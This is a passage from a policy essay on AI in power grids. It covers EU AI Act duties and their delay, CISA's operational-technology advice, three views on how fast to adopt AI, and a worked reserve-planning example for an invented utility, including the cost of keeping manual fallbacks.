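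After release, the maker has to repeat the assessment if it makes a "substantial modification". This means a change in the system's purpose, or a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. The FDA's approach is similar, but the FDA reads the plan before authorising it, while the maker of an infrastructure system would be approving its own plan.

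The maker also has to collect performance data on the system for as long as it is in use. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the maker becomes aware of the incident, so they don't help catch faults that nobody has noticed.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start for infrastructure in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system already in service by its date mostly escapes the duties until its design changes significantly. A company therefore has a reason to install a system before the deadline and then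 leave it unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

### Voluntary advice for plants and control rooms

The most practical document for a utility is probably CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint advice from nine security agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators.

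The agencies recommend testing an AI system on dedicated equipment, then on a realistic copy of the plant with real hardware, before using it in live service. Operators should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. Suppose a generator develops a fault on 1 day in 1,000, and a model catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore them.

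Operators should also log the AI's actions separately from those of people and other machines, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation. The agencies want limits on AI that controls equipment without a person's approval. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This advice seems to rule out a language model that decides which customers lose power in an emergency. It is less clear whether it rules out ERCOT's idea of a model that recommends cuts to an operator, who may have only minutes to disagree.

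Nobody outside the company checks any of this, and the agencies stress that every action is voluntary. They also point out that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

### Three views on how fast to go

Sharma and Pursiainen would limit AI's role according to the task. They accept full automation for routine work and for jobs too fast for people, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. For predictive maintenance, the AI can act while a person watches and can take over. A person has to approve decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore power after a failure. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them.

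Sharma and Pursiainen's argument for these limits would hold even if test results were much better, because they think that crises in connected infrastructure will keep producing events that no training data contained. They admit that people also decide badly under stress, so they want both people and AI involved, with a lot of training and exercises. They reason from earlier research and ran no tests of their own. Their approach also leaves a practical difficulty, because a chain of failures on a grid can begin as a routine event, and the system may still be in automatic mode when the crisis starts.

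In the Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues care more about timing. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in, so they want operators and governments to apply established resilience practices now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* draws the same lesson from remote connections.

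The comparison is good evidence that adding protection later is hard. But utilities kept those connections, presumably because they were worth having, and requiring full security in 1995 might have deprived them of years of benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that resilience is worth the investment. He expects accidents with AI to keep happening, so firms and countries that recover well could end up ahead of those that adopted AI first. His argument rests on scenarios, so it shows how resilience could be an advantage but not how often it will be. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) also rejects a wait-and-see approach and makes resilience the main goal of AI policy.

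The third view is that waiting does harm too. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, by Kalra and Groves, makes this case for self-driving cars. It compares allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the scenarios, the early start saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands, because the cars prevent some deaths straight away and improve faster once they are on the road. If human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and cars that are 10% safer do a quarter of the driving instead, they prevent 1,000 deaths a year even before they improve.

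Waymo's record has strengthened this argument. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those crashes would have happened if regulators had first required 271 million miles of evidence, which Waymo could hardly have collected without driving.

But nobody could have enforced a rule that allows cars once they are 10% safer. It takes billions of miles of driving to show even a 20% reduction in the death rate, and about four times as many to show a 10% reduction. A regulator who wants to start early has to approve the cars on other evidence and be ready to take them off the road. The argument also assumes that mistakes stay small enough for the regulator to react in time, which is more likely for cars than for a power grid.

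### The utility on its coldest day

All three views can be tried on the invented utility. Suppose its old rule held 600 MW of reserve in every hour, and the model needs only 300 MW on average. If reserve costs $10 per megawatt for each hour, the model saves

300 × 8,760 × $10 ≈ $26 million a year

On the coldest evening in decades, the model's central forecast of demand at 6 pm is 5,800 MW, and the utility has another 300 MW in reserve. But in such cold, heat pumps switch to electric backup heaters, which never happened in the training data. Demand reaches 6,350 MW, 250 MW more than the utility can supply, and 50,000 homes using 5 kW each lose power for two hours.

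| View | What the utility may do | Cost per year | The coldest evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded role | Use the model except on the ten coldest days, when the old rule applies | $0.7 million in lost savings | Nobody loses power, with 50 MW to spare |
| Resilience now | Use the model all year, but pay factories to cut 150 MW when asked and keep the old rule ready | About $3 million | 20,000 homes lose power |
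| No delay | Use the model all year | Nothing | 50,000 homes lose power |

The bounded role does best here partly because the failure came on a day the limit covered. If the weather feed had failed on a mild evening in October, the old rule would have been off and the factories would have helped more. The utility could do both for under $4 million and keep most of the savings. A regulator who refused the model until it had a proven record in extreme cold would give up $26 million a year, possibly for decades, because such evenings are rare.

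The type of limit also matters. If the rule had only required an operator to approve the model's figure, she would have seen a reserve of 300 MW, the same as on most days, and would probably have approved it.

Switching back during the afternoon wouldn't have been enough either. If demand ran well above the forecast at 3 pm, the operator could return to the old rule within minutes. But a cold power station may take many hours to start, so the extra 300 MW would not actually be available at 6 pm.

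On money alone, the third view beats waiting. If each megawatt-hour of lost power costs customers $10,000, the cuts that evening cost $5 million. Even if that happened every five years, the average would be $1 million a year, far less than the savings. But if the shortage made the whole grid collapse for ten hours, the cost would be about $635 million, not counting deaths from cold. The model would then lose money if it added more than about 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a collapse. By the 3/p rule, it would take 75 years without a collapse to show from operation alone that the yearly chance is below 4%. The utility has to rely on limits, fallbacks and engineering analysis because it can't gather enough operating experience in time.

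### What it takes to switch back

All three views depend on the utility being able to stop using the model. CISA tells operators to make sure any process that uses AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, and to include in their emergency plans ways to bypass the AI. That takes people, practice, contracts and equipment, which tend to disappear if nobody pays to keep them.

Manual operation may need more staff than the utility still employs. If the model replaced one desk in a control room that runs day and night, keeping that desk staffed as a backup would take about five people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, and a manager looking for savings may want to cut them because they have little to do while the model is working.

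Even if the jobs remain, CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. New staff may never have learned them. If 10% of operators leave and are replaced each year, more than half of those working seven years after the model took over will have joined since then. To keep operators in practice, the utility could set the reserve by the old rule one day a month, which would cost about $860,000 a year in extra reserve. With five crews taking turns, each would get two or three days of practice a year, and some of those days should be cold. The agencies also suggest training staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

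A second supplier protects the utility if the first one fails, raises its prices or withdraws the model. The second supplier's system needs its own test record, so it should run in shadow before the utility needs it. A second supplier helps less if both suppliers use the same weather feed, cloud company or underlying language model. The contract with the first supplier matters too. CISA advises buyers to ask for control over turning AI features on and off, and ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier. The utility should also keep its own copy of the data that a new supplier would need for training.

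Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and communications. If the model runs in a distant data centre, a blackout could cut the utility off from the model just when operators have to restart the grid. The fallback therefore has to work on site, with its own power supply.

Removing the model gets harder as more systems use its output. In the first year, perhaps only the dispatch rules read the forecast. Five years later, a dozen programs might read it, including those that set prices, charge batteries and schedule repairs. If one team needs four weeks to change and retest each program, removing the model takes nearly a year. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. With one, the utility would at least know what it has to change. The inventory is easy to keep from the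 start but hard to reconstruct later, especially if other teams have used the forecasts without asking.

A utility can also become dependent on the model by closing power stations. Because the model needs less reserve, the utility may close an old 300 MW station. An operator can still switch to the old rule in minutes, but that rule requires 600 MW of reserve, and the utility now has only 300 MW and would need years to build a replacement. A regulator could make the utility keep the station in working order until the model has been used through several hard winters, with customers paying for it out of the savings.
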